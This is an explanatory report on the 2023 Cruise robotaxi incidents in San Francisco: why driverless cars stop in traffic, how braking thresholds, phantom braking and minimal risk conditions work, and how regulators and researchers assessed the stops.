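# Robotaxis that stop in traffic: the 2023 Cruise incidents and how to evaluate cautious driving systems

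## How a driverless taxi decides to stop, and what happened in San Francisco

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with no human driver on board. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and Waymo both ran robotaxis on the public streets of San Francisco in 2022 and 2023. Residents, transit workers and firefighters soon reported cars that had stopped in traffic lanes, in intersections, on crosswalks and outside a fire station. Some stayed until a company employee arrived. Cruise drove far more driverless miles in the city than Waymo and drew most of the complaints. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, and GM gave up on the robotaxi business about fourteen months later.

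Engineers want a driving system to stop when something goes wrong, which makes these incidents hard to judge. Some of the cars may have stopped for a hazard that was not there. Others had a faulty door or a dropped data connection. These problems need different fixes, since better object recognition does not help a car that is waiting on a phone network. Anyone evaluating a cautious driving system therefore needs to count the stops caused by misperception separately from those with other causes.

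### From a frame of sensor data to the brakes

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped area, a speed limit and a range of weather. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of modules, each passing its output to the next.

A frame of data is a single view from the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). GM and Cruise specified at least ten full views a second for the Origin, a planned vehicle that was to share the existing cars' software. At ten views a second, a car driving at 25 miles an hour towards a person standing at the kerb travels a little over a metre between frames.

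The software first works out where the car is, a step called localisation, by matching the frame against a stored three-dimensional map of lanes, signals and crosswalks. Perception then turns the sensor data into a list of objects, with their types and positions. For example, a cluster of laser returns and a patch of camera pixels become one entry for a pedestrian standing still 30 metres ahead, with a confidence score. Prediction estimates where each object will move next, including how likely the pedestrian is to stay put or step out. Planning chooses the car's path and speed based on those forecasts and the traffic rules. If the pedestrian is likely enough to step out, the plan includes slowing down. Control turns the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. A tenth of a second later, the sequence runs again on fresh data, and the plan may change.

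A mistaken stop can start at any point in the chain. Perception may classify a drifting plastic bag as a pedestrian, and the car will brake even if prediction and planning work perfectly. Perception may correctly identify a person, but prediction may wrongly forecast that they will step into the road. Or the car may correctly perceive and predict everything around it, including a double-parked lorry ahead, but the planner may find no permitted way round. Only the first of these is a perception failure, though someone watching from the pavement would see a stopped car in all three cases. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) sorts failures in test driving into six categories: localisation, perception, prediction, planning, control and system.

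Tandon and colleagues note that "end-to-end" systems, which learn to go from sensor data to driving with fewer separate modules, have begun to challenge the older structure. With these systems, it is harder to tell whether a bad stop came from a perception error or a planning error.

### Four ways of coming to a halt

Most stops are ordinary yields. The planner stops the car for a red light or a person in a crosswalk, then drives on when the light changes or the person has crossed. Some intentional yields look strange from outside. A car stopped at a green light, for example, might be responding to an emergency vehicle. At a state hearing in August 2023, Cruise's San Francisco manager, Greg Dieterich, said the company's cars pulled over for emergency vehicles approaching from behind or in the oncoming lane (California Public Utilities Commission, *Reporters' Transcript*, 2023). If they detected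 a siren but could not locate the vehicle, they stopped before the next intersection. In rare cases, such as when an emergency vehicle was in the cross traffic, they stopped in the lane.

In emergency braking, the system brakes because it calculates that a collision is about to happen. The AI Incident Database's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a copy of a notice Cruise filed with federal regulators, describes one such mechanism, the "reflexive planner". It braked hard during a left turn across oncoming traffic when the ADS determined that nothing less would avoid a severe front-end crash. Such a stop may last only seconds. It mainly endangers anyone close behind, or the car itself if it stops in someone's path.

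A car may also stop because it is waiting for advice. Cruise had remote assistance staff in Arizona, several hundred miles away. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, explains that they intervened only after the car's software sent a request, and that the software determined if and when to pause for an answer. The staff could look through the car's cameras and confirm what an object was or that the intended path was clear. They had no remote steering wheel. At the August hearing, Waymo's managers described a similar arrangement in which staff suggest a path and the car's system evaluates the suggestion before acting on it. The length of such a pause depends on people and phone networks as well as on software.

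A minimal risk condition (MRC) is the stable, stopped state the car brings itself to when it cannot or should not continue the trip. The car may do this because of a hardware fault, weather the system is not built for, a lost link to the company's computers, or a command from remote staff. An MRC is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, but the definition does not require the car to stop in a good place for anyone else on the street.

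### Why an MRC may end in the traffic lane

Cruise designed its cars to respond to a problem by either pulling over at the nearest safe stopping place or making a controlled stop in their lane. The choice depended on how severe the problem was and how much of the car still worked.

To pull over, a car needs working steering, reliable sensing to the side and rear, a gap in the traffic and a free stretch of kerb, whereas stopping in the lane requires only brakes. A car with a more serious fault is therefore more likely to stop in a traffic lane. Pulling over is also not always safer. In October 2023, a Cruise car that had just struck a pedestrian dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Koopman suspects, though he has no document to prove it, that Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over immediately in response to public criticism of blocked lanes.

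The case for stopping is that a car that moves less is less likely to hit anything. Tandon and colleagues point out that this assumes surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. San Francisco's officials thought it often could not. In an August letter to federal regulators, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) wrote that most of the incidents reported to it were unexpected stops in places where they created "unusual hazards" and did not reflect minimal risk. The city also wrote that cars often stopped diagonally across more than one lane.

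An MRC can be brief if the fault clears or remote staff get the car going again. It becomes an immobilisation when the car does not soon move off by itself. If Cruise then had to send people out, it called this a vehicle retrieval event (VRE). Cruise executives told the August hearing that in about a quarter of VREs, field staff cleared debris or another blockage without touching the car. In about 37 percent they had to interact with the car to restart it, and in about 34 percent they took it back to a Cruise facility. The average VRE took 14 minutes to resolve.

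Waymo used a different count, which included a car only if it had reached an MRC while serving a public rider, staff or first responders had then retrieved it, and it had stopped where other road users would probably not expect a stopped car. Only 26 of Cruise's 177 retrievals in the first half of 2023 and early July involved a car with a passenger aboard, so most would not have counted under Waymo's rider criterion.

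City officials objected to counting retrievals alone. Their letter distinguished the cars that needed physical retrieval from the larger number that reached an MRC, and both from cars that looked paralysed to people nearby but were not in an MRC by Cruise's definition. As an apparent example of the last group, they cited two Cruise cars that blocked traffic after meeting construction cones at Fourth and Bryant Streets on 5 August 2023. The city argued that retrievals might be the smallest group of stops that mattered, and that data on them alone "would obscure as much as it reveals". The objection seems right, because a stationary car delays a bus behind it by the same amount whether or not a technician later has to retrieve the car.

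### Who regulated the cars

Two California agencies regulated robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits to test and deploy driverless vehicles on public roads, and could suspend those permits. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated passenger service, including whether a company could charge for rides. The CPUC required a company to hold an active DMV deployment permit before it would authorise a commercial driverless service, and it could later modify or revoke that authorisation.

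At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, collects crash reports and investigates defects. Its investigations are slow. In December 2023, for example, the agency gave Cruise up to six more weeks to answer one set of questions, partly because someone had to review the data by hand.

San Francisco had no power over permits. It could collect complaints, write letters and ask the state to act. The city had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before allowing expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). When the city protested against Cruise's plans, CPUC staff ruled that its arguments fell outside the permitted grounds for a protest and treated the document as a comment. Cruise argued that the cars' technical performance was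 a matter for the DMV, and that the city could already issue citations for non-moving violations.

### Cruise's rise and suspension

According to Cruise (2022), the company was founded in San Francisco in 2013. GM acquired it in 2016. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) first approved a paid driverless service on 6 June 2022, according to *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)*, a filing by the city's transport agency, SFMTA. The approval covered 30 cars, between 10 pm and 6 am, in a limited area that excluded downtown. That December, Cruise applied to serve the whole city at all hours.

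On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise charge fares for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any time of day. Cruise could already offer these rides for free, according to the commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). Cruise's head of government affairs, Prashanthi Rao Raman, had told the commissioners that they were not voting on the number of cars. City officials answered that fares would pay for growth. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco's Motion to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization* (2023) put the existing fleet at 390 and cited chief executive Kyle Vogt, who had spoken in July of expanding to several times that size within six months.

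The commission's draft resolution, which SFMTA quoted back to it in May, had acknowledged that "unplanned stops in unsafe locations create hazards for passengers and other road users". The commission approved the expansion anyway and left new rules to a later proceeding.

A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV asked the company to halve the number of cars it had on the road, as InsideEVs reported. The crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian happened on 2 October. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites findings that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV's suspension order adds that Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over manoeuvre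 at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. On 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and concentrate on driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving personal cars.

California regulators suspended Cruise's driverless service after an injury and a dispute about disclosure. The blocked lanes were not the formal reason, so no regulator had to determine why the cars kept stopping.

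### How much of it was misperception?

At the August hearing, Cruise's Raman gave a partial answer by breaking down the company's 177 retrievals between 1 January and 18 July 2023 by cause. Product issues caused about 54 percent, and her examples were in-vehicle tablets, windows and doors. Interference by the public, such as tyre slashing, caused about 22 percent. Remote staff ordering an MRC too early out of caution caused about 17 percent, and loss of service caused about 7 percent.

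Perception does not appear on that list, but this is weak evidence that it played no part. Cruise did not say how much of "product issues" was doors and tablets and how much was driving software. The over-cautious remote workers were responding to requests from cars, and the cars may have sent some of those requests because the software could not classify an object. Most importantly, the list leaves out every car that misread something, blocked a lane for several minutes and then drove away. Waymo's account has a similar gap. One reason it gave for its stops was that the car could not find a path before staff arrived. This suggests a planning failure, but perception can also cause it by wrongly detecting an obstacle in the path.

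Other records have even less detail. California requires companies to report each time a test car drops out of autonomous mode, but the US Department of Transportation found that only 4 percent of the reports for 2022 and 2023 gave a distinct description of the event. Tandon and colleagues sorted incidents using public accounts. They list a perception fault in five of their eleven entries, and in four of those they list another fault as well. But they worked largely from news stories and hearings, without the cars' logs, which makes some of their classifications uncertain. For example, they classify a ten-car standstill in August 2023 as a control failure, although Cruise had first blamed the cars' data connection. To tell a misperceived hazard from a bad forecast or a lost connection, an investigator needs to know what was on the car's list of objects when it braked, and in 2023 that information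 was mostly held by the companies.

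## Why a cautious system stops for hazards that are not there

A driving system's detections and forecasts are rarely certain, but its planner still has to brake or carry on. Engineers therefore have to choose how likely a hazard must be before the car brakes. If they set this threshold too low, the car brakes hard with no real hazard ahead, a false positive known as phantom braking. If they set it too high, the car sometimes fails to react to a real hazard, which is a false negative.

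### How likely does a hazard have to be?

Suppose the car detects something in its path that has probability p of being a real hazard. C_hit is the harm from a collision and C_stop is the harm from a needless stop, in the same units. This simple model assumes that braking always prevents the collision and that stopping for a real hazard does no harm.

If the car brakes, it pays C_stop only when the hazard turns out to be false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_stop. If it carries on, it pays C_hit only when the hazard is real, so the expected cost is p × C_hit. Braking is the cheaper choice when p × C_hit is greater than (1 − p) × C_stop, which rearranges to:

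p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_hit)

In this hypothetical example, C_hit is 1,000. A needless stop on an empty street might carry a penalty of 1, so the car should brake whenever p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. With a bus close behind, the penalty might be 10, which raises the threshold to about 1 percent. If the car would stop in the path of oncoming cars, the penalty might be 200, and the threshold rises to 200/1,200, or about 17 percent.

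So a detection with a 5 percent chance of being real should stop the car in the first two places but not in the third. No single threshold is right everywhere, so the planner has to predict where the car would come to rest before determining whether braking is the cautious option. In Cruise's June 2022 crash, a robotaxi stopped in the third kind of place when it braked partway through a left turn, and an oncoming car hit it.

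The simple formula also favors stopping there slightly too much, because an oncoming driver can hit a stationary robotaxi whether or not the original hazard was real. If the stop carries a penalty of 200 either way, the car should brake only when p × 1,000 is greater than 200, so the threshold is 20 percent.

All of this depends on p being well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about one in a hundred of the objects the detector scores at 1 percent is a real hazard. If the detector's scores are ten times too high, the car will brake for hazards ten times less likely than its engineers intended, even though they chose the right threshold.

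### Most alarms are false even when the sensors are good

Because real hazards are rare among the ambiguous things a car detects, most of its stops can be needless even if it seldom mistakes a harmless object for a hazard. Suppose a car makes a million ambiguous detections, of which 1 in 10,000 is a real hazard. That makes 100 real hazards and 999,900 harmless objects. If the system stops for 99.9 percent of the real hazards and 0.1 percent of the harmless objects, it makes about 100 necessary stops and 1,000 needless ones.

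If a driving system encounters 100 real hazards and one million harmless objects, and correctly identifies 99.9 percent of each, it will stop about 100 times for hazards and about 1,000 times for harmless objects, so about 91 percent of its stops will be needless.

Although most alarms are false, the system is not too cautious. Each alarm has about a 9 percent chance of being real, which is well above the braking thresholds for the empty street and the street with the bus, but below the threshold for stopping in front of oncoming traffic. The table compares the total harm from braking at every alarm with the total harm from ignoring them all.

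| Where the car would stop | C_stop | Threshold | Cost of braking at every alarm | Cost of ignoring every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty street | 1 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| Lane with a bus close behind | 10 | 1% | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Path of oncoming cars | 200 | 17% | about 200,000 | about 100,000 |

A count of needless stops is therefore not enough to show that a system has bad judgement. An evaluator also needs to know where the car stopped and how many real hazards the system caught at the same setting.

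*Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem using signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions based on noisy evidence. The paper compares two settings for an imaginary car with the same sensors. On the cautious setting, the car misses 1 percent of real hazards but brakes 75 percent of the time when nothing is there. On the other setting, it brakes needlessly only 1 percent of the time but misses 75 percent of real hazards. Making the car brake less readily therefore reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards. To reduce both, engineers have to improve the car's ability to tell hazards from noise.

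Berge and colleagues think manufacturers probably prefer the cautious end, for safety and liability reasons. They also report cases from trials of automated shuttle buses. In one trial, cyclists often triggered phantom braking just by overtaking. In another, high grass beside the road triggered emergency braking until someone cut it.

### Waiting for a second look

False detections often disappear quickly, so one remedy is to wait briefly before braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested what happens when an attacker makes a car's lidar report obstacles that do not exist. In simulated highway driving, a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of runs. In nearly three quarters of those cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, or about three frames at ten frames a second. No collisions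 followed, but in 38.7 percent of the affected runs the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds. These were deliberate attacks, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary sensor noise has the same effect. They suggest, however, that a car requiring half a second of consistent evidence before braking would ignore many phantoms.

Waiting for confirmation delays the reaction to real hazards. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup brake that acts only after urgent readings in consecutive scans. In simulated trials with objects crossing the car's path, it braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases, or 1.12 percent. But it braked in only 26,276 of the 34,663 cases where braking could have prevented a collision, missing about a quarter.

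The designers accept this because the brake is a last resort, and they expect the main driving system to handle anything that stays visible for several scans. Missing a quarter of avoidable collisions would be hard to defend in a main braking system. A false-alarm rate of 1.12 percent is also not especially low when real hazards are rare. In the base-rate example above, it would produce about 11,000 needless stops.

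### Uber's one-second delay

Uber built this kind of delay into its test cars, and in March 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and published a second-by-second record in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

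A woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was doing about 44 miles an hour, with a safety driver at the wheel. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new, stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

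At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner generated a path round her. At 1.2 seconds, the software predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, and the car could no longer steer round her. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, which Uber's design treated as an emergency.

In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to take over, but it did not alert the driver when that second began. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. The system then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had reserved hard braking for collisions that the car could still prevent. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

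Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB wrote that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. But it objected to Uber combining the delay with two other decisions, which were to rule out hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash and to switch off the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone.

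Removing the delay alone might not have achieved much. Uber also limited how quickly the car's braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but it had only 1.2. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which cuts the time to about a third of a second.

Uber phased out the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own account of tests at up to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Uber had also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross mid-block. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before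 it. Better perception and prediction helped more here than any choice of threshold could have, because a car that recognises a hazard that early can slow gently, and a false alarm then does much less harm.

A robotaxi has no driver to notice a hazard that its software dismisses. Its designers therefore have good reason to make it respond to weaker evidence than Uber's system did, and to accept more needless stops as a result.

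### When every path looks unsafe

A car can also stop for a nonexistent hazard even when it has identified everything around it correctly. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem," in which a robot's surroundings become so complicated that its planner rejects every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stands still, even though people are walking through the same space.

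Part of the cause is that forecasts become less certain further into the future. Suppose a robot's estimate of a pedestrian's walking speed could be off by half a metre per second. The pedestrian could be up to half a metre either side of the forecast position after one second, and up to two metres after four. If two pedestrians are walking four metres apart, the areas they might occupy will have met by then. A planner that avoids both areas can no longer use the gap between the pedestrians, and with a few more people it has no gaps left.

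Researchers had mostly tried to fix this by making the forecasts more precise. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that precision cannot be enough. If a row of people were walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, the planner would find no way through, even with a perfect forecast of where each of them would walk if the robot were not there. Such a forecast leaves out that people make room for each other, and would probably make room for the robot too.

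Trautman tested this in a busy student dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, over 488 runs. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner. The cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. In one run, the planner that ignored cooperation did not freeze but swerved so far to avoid people that the robot hit a wall. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise treats modelling mutual avoidance as necessary for moving through a dense crowd.

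A robotaxi could get stuck in the same way at a busy crosswalk even if it had correctly detected and located every object around it. The absence of phantom objects in its logs therefore wouldn't show that the stop was justified. The dining hall results apply only partly to streets, though, because a car that wrongly expects someone to step aside may kill them, while a small robot would bump into them. Designers of robotaxis therefore have good reason to be wary of relying on people's cooperation.

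### What causes phantom braking?

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the cause of phantom braking "is still a mystery". She links it to a broader weakness in neural networks, which make their best guess from labelled examples. In her view, they lack "judgment in the face of uncertainty", meaning they cannot assess whether a guess is good enough to act on when information is missing.

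Driving systems do compute confidence measures for detection, forecasting and planning, as Tandon and colleagues describe, so Cummings's point is too strong if taken literally. A narrower version holds, because the braking rule works only if p is roughly right, and p is least reliable in scenes unlike the training data, where a car is also most likely to need it.

Engineers and companies have offered several explanations for sudden braking:

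- **Drivers behind follow too closely.** Cummings says experts first blamed rear-end crashes on this, and companies still cite inattentive following. It may explain why a braking car gets hit, but it cannot explain why the car braked.
- **The threshold is low.** This is the account that Berge and colleagues give. A car tuned to miss almost nothing will sometimes brake for a blowing leaf.
- **Perception reports an object that does not exist.** A shadow is Cummings's example.
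- **The object is real but the distance is wrong.** In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, making obstacles seem closer than they were raised the frequency of emergency braking by 46.2 percent.
- **The object is real but the forecast is wrong.** The car brakes for a cyclist or driver who was never going to enter its path.

Most of these explanations can be true at once. A low threshold lets weak evidence make a car brake, and the last three explain where that evidence comes from.

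Cummings has since favored perception as the explanation. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), she examined more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars over two years. In nearly half, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind. About half involved a self-driving car detecting an object that did not exist, and only 10 percent involved one failing to detect an object that did.

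Those figures would answer much of the question about misperception, at least for crashes, if they held up, but there are reasons to doubt them. Public crash reports seldom show what was on the car's object list. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Reports* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored how well such reports captured what happened. The average was 0.97 for the broad outline of a crash but 0.48 for the details of how the vehicles interacted. Rear-end crashes involving a stopped self-driving car were the largest group in the data, at 27.4 percent, and a car in that group may have stopped for a red light or for a phantom.

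The share of rear-end crashes can also be misleading. If a car rarely hits anything, a high proportion of its crashes will be ones in which someone else hit it, even if it brakes perfectly. Cummings may be right that false detections are common, but we can't tell from public reports.

### Should stopping be the default?

The first reason to stop when in doubt is that C_hit is large. A collision can kill someone, while a blocked lane can usually be cleared in minutes, so even a small chance of hitting someone outweighs a good deal of inconvenience. Stopping also gives the system time to gather information. After five seconds at a standstill, the car has another fifty frames of data, the ambiguous object may have moved, and remote staff may have looked at it through the cameras.

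Safety is also easier to prove for a robot that stops. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains proofs about several definitions of safe movement. Under one of them, "passive safety", a collision can happen only if something runs into the robot while it is stationary. This guarantee is attractive to a company because it does not depend on how well anyone else can brake. Despite her criticism, Cummings calls stopping under unresolved uncertainty "an important safety feature".

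But the same work notes that a passively safe robot may "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", leaving others no way to avoid it. A stricter definition, "passive friendly safety", requires the robot to leave other road users enough room to avoid a collision too. To prove that a car meets it, engineers have to assume a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for everyone nearby. A robotaxi that stops just past a blind bend could be passively safe without meeting this stricter definition.

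Stops also mostly harm people other than those who set the threshold. A company whose car hits a pedestrian faces lawsuits and may lose its permit. When its car blocks a lane, bus passengers are delayed, and Tandon and colleagues note that emergency crews may have extra work. If a company counts only its own losses, it will set C_stop too low, and its cars will stop too readily and in the wrong places. Stopping can be physically dangerous too. In 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of braking Zoox cars, and the company later told NHTSA that its software had sometimes "braked unnecessarily hard".

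The case for stopping still holds on a quiet street or at the kerb, where C_stop is small. The reply is much stronger when the car is in a junction, blocking a fire station's exit, or moving at speed with someone close behind.

A small simulator test by Berge and colleagues suggests how little room a cyclist behind the car can have. A cyclist rode at nearly 30 kilometres an hour behind an automated car that sometimes stopped at crossings for no reason. The rider took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds to begin braking. At that speed a bicycle covers about 13 metres in 1.6 seconds, and the car was only 14 to 21 metres ahead, measured from centre to centre. The only rider was one of the researchers, who knew the car might brake at the crossings. A cyclist who did not expect this would probably need longer.

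## Reconstructed cases: what the cars got wrong

The companies held the logs, so the best evidence about why a particular car stopped is usually an admission by its operator. Cruise was an interested party, but it had little to gain by inventing faults in its own software, and its recall notices describe specific errors. Police and regulators sometimes add their own findings. Passengers and bystanders can report what a car did, often with video, but they have to guess why.

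### Braking in front of a real car

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car heading east on Geary Boulevard began a left turn at Spruce Street, across the path of an oncoming Toyota Prius. The crash injured people in both cars, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 293*.

The Prius was going about 40 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the Prius would obey the lane markings and turn right. Both cars would then have entered Spruce Street at the same moment, and the software calculated that they would have a severe front-end collision. The reflexive planner, Cruise's emergency braking feature, stopped the Cruise car partway through its turn. The Prius went straight and hit the Cruise car near the right rear wheel.

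Cruise admitted in its recall notice, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the prediction was wrong, but argued that it was reasonable because the Prius was in a turning lane, which "reasonably indicated" that it would turn. Cummings disagreed in IEEE Spectrum, citing a report by the car safety expert Michael Woon, and wrote that no turn was physically possible at that speed. Arithmetic supports her. On a corner with a ten-metre radius, a car at 40 miles an hour would need a sideways acceleration of more than three times gravity, and ordinary tyres can manage about one. The Prius could still have turned if it had braked hard first, so the software needed to check whether the car was slowing down as well as which lane it was in.

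The police found the driver of the Prius most at fault, for speeding in a turn-only lane, but that finding doesn't settle whether the robotaxi should have stopped where it did. None of these accounts suggests that the robotaxi misperceived the Prius. It placed the car in the correct lane but wrongly predicted that it would turn. The planner then made the consequences worse by stopping the robotaxi in the one place where a Prius that didn't turn would hit it.

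Cruise responded by disabling unprotected left turns (turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow) for its whole fleet and shrinking its service area. It gradually brought the turns back after a software update on 6 July, which it said would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. In the recall notice, Cruise wrote that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one event, the rate is very uncertain, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 5 million. The count also seems to include only crashes, not needless hard stops. If the reflexive planner had stranded other cars in junctions without a crash, those turns would apparently have counted as successes.

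A similar crash happened late on 17 August 2023 at 26th and Mission Streets. A Cruise car stopped in the intersection as a grey car approached at speed and hit it. Underscore SF's *Self-Driving Cruise Cars Get Into Two Big Crashes in San Francisco* (2023) gives two versions. Witnesses told local reporter Eleni Balakrishnan that the grey car had a green light and that the robotaxi "just stopped in the middle of the road". A Cruise spokesperson said that the grey car ran a red light at high speed and that the robotaxi, which had the green, detected it and braked moments before the collision. Both cars were badly damaged, but the occupants seemed to be all right.

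Video seems to support Cruise's account of the lights. In Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert linked to footage apparently of this crash and wrote that the other car had blatantly tried to run a red light. He also saw "deer in the headlights" behaviour in the robotaxi. Both can be true, because a car can have the right of way and still stop in a bad place. If Cruise's account is right, perception worked here too. But Cruise did not explain whether the software had calculated that braking would help or simply braked for any predicted collision, regardless of where the car would end up.

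Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had taken about 36 rides in Cruise's driverless taxis, suspected the second. *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part II* (Brooks, 2023) describes his ride across Divisadero Street on Filbert Street on the night of 19 October 2023. Another car was coming quickly down the hill to his left. Although nothing was ahead of it, his taxi braked harder than he had ever felt a Cruise taxi brake and almost stopped in the other car's path. The other driver slowed, the taxi moved on, and nobody was hurt.

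Brooks guessed that Cruise had set its cars to freeze when a collision was imminent, because being hit while stationary is better than running into someone. He says he has "no knowledge of whether this is true or not". His guess is plausible, since it describes a car built only to be passively safe. But a passenger would have felt the same braking if the car had falsely detected something in the road ahead or misjudged when the other car would arrive. Brooks is a reliable witness to the braking and to the empty road in front of him, but he couldn't see which objects the car had detected.

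Braking can be the wrong response to a car coming from the side. As a rough example, suppose a robotaxi is crossing a junction at 9 metres per second, or about 20 miles an hour, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It stops after 1.3 seconds, having covered nearly 6 metres. Without braking, it would have covered nearly 12 metres in that time. The difference is almost two lane widths. Stopping short by that distance may prevent a collision if the robotaxi has not yet reached the other car's path, but if it is already in that path, it may have needed the extra distance to get clear.

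A Cruise car also stopped in the way of a lorry on 7 August 2023, at Stanyan and Oak Streets near Golden Gate Park. According to CDLLife (2023), Cruise said its robotaxi had been following another car round the lorry, stopped when the lorry began to move, and was then struck on the passenger side. InsideEVs judged from the video that the trailer had been swinging wide in a turn. The collision disabled one of the robotaxi's tyres and damaged a mirror and a camera. The hazard was again real, but it is unclear from Cruise's account whether the software failed to predict the trailer's sweep or predicted it and found no better option than to stop.

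On the same night as the Mission Street crash, another Cruise car entered the junction of Polk and Turk Streets on a green light, braked too late and collided with a fire truck. In a statement quoted in KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, Cruise's Greg Dieterich said that buildings hid the side street and that the car detected the siren as soon as it stood out from background noise. The truck's path was harder to predict because the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light. Under the siren rule that Dieterich had described to state regulators that month, the car should have stopped before the junction, but it presumably picked out the siren too late to do so. In this case the company did describe a limit of perception, along with a difficult prediction, but the car was not cautious enough.

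### Cones on the road and cones on the bonnet

The two Cruise cars that stopped at construction cones at Fourth and Bryant Streets on 5 August 2023 are harder to explain. The City and County of San Francisco inferred from a bystander's social media post that the cars were not in a minimal risk condition (MRC), but did not explain what had gone wrong inside them.

Several explanations fit. The software may have misjudged where the cones were and treated an open lane as closed, in which case Cruise would have needed better object detection. It may have located the cones correctly but had no way around them without crossing a line that the planner would not cross, in which case Cruise would have needed looser driving rules. Or the cars may have requested advice from remote staff and been waiting for an answer, in which case Cruise would have needed more staff or a faster connection.

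Later that month, a Cruise car drove into a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue and got stuck in wet concrete, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Collides With San Francisco Fire Truck, One Injured*. Whichever part of the software was at fault, the car treated a closed road as open. This complicates the Bryant Street case, because making cars readier to treat a few cones as a closure would probably keep them out of more wet concrete but also make them stop at more roadworks they could have driven through.

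Activists had already found that a single cone could disable a robotaxi. In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a group that campaigns against the dominance of cars, began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo vehicles. It timed the campaign, called the "Week of Cone", to precede a state hearing on expanding both services, then expected on 13 July. Fortune (2023) quotes the group's instructions to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and place the cone gently on the bonnet. When KQED watched two activists do this, the car's side lights began flashing orange and it stayed where it was. Disabled cars remained stuck until a technician came to reset them, according to KSL-TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*.

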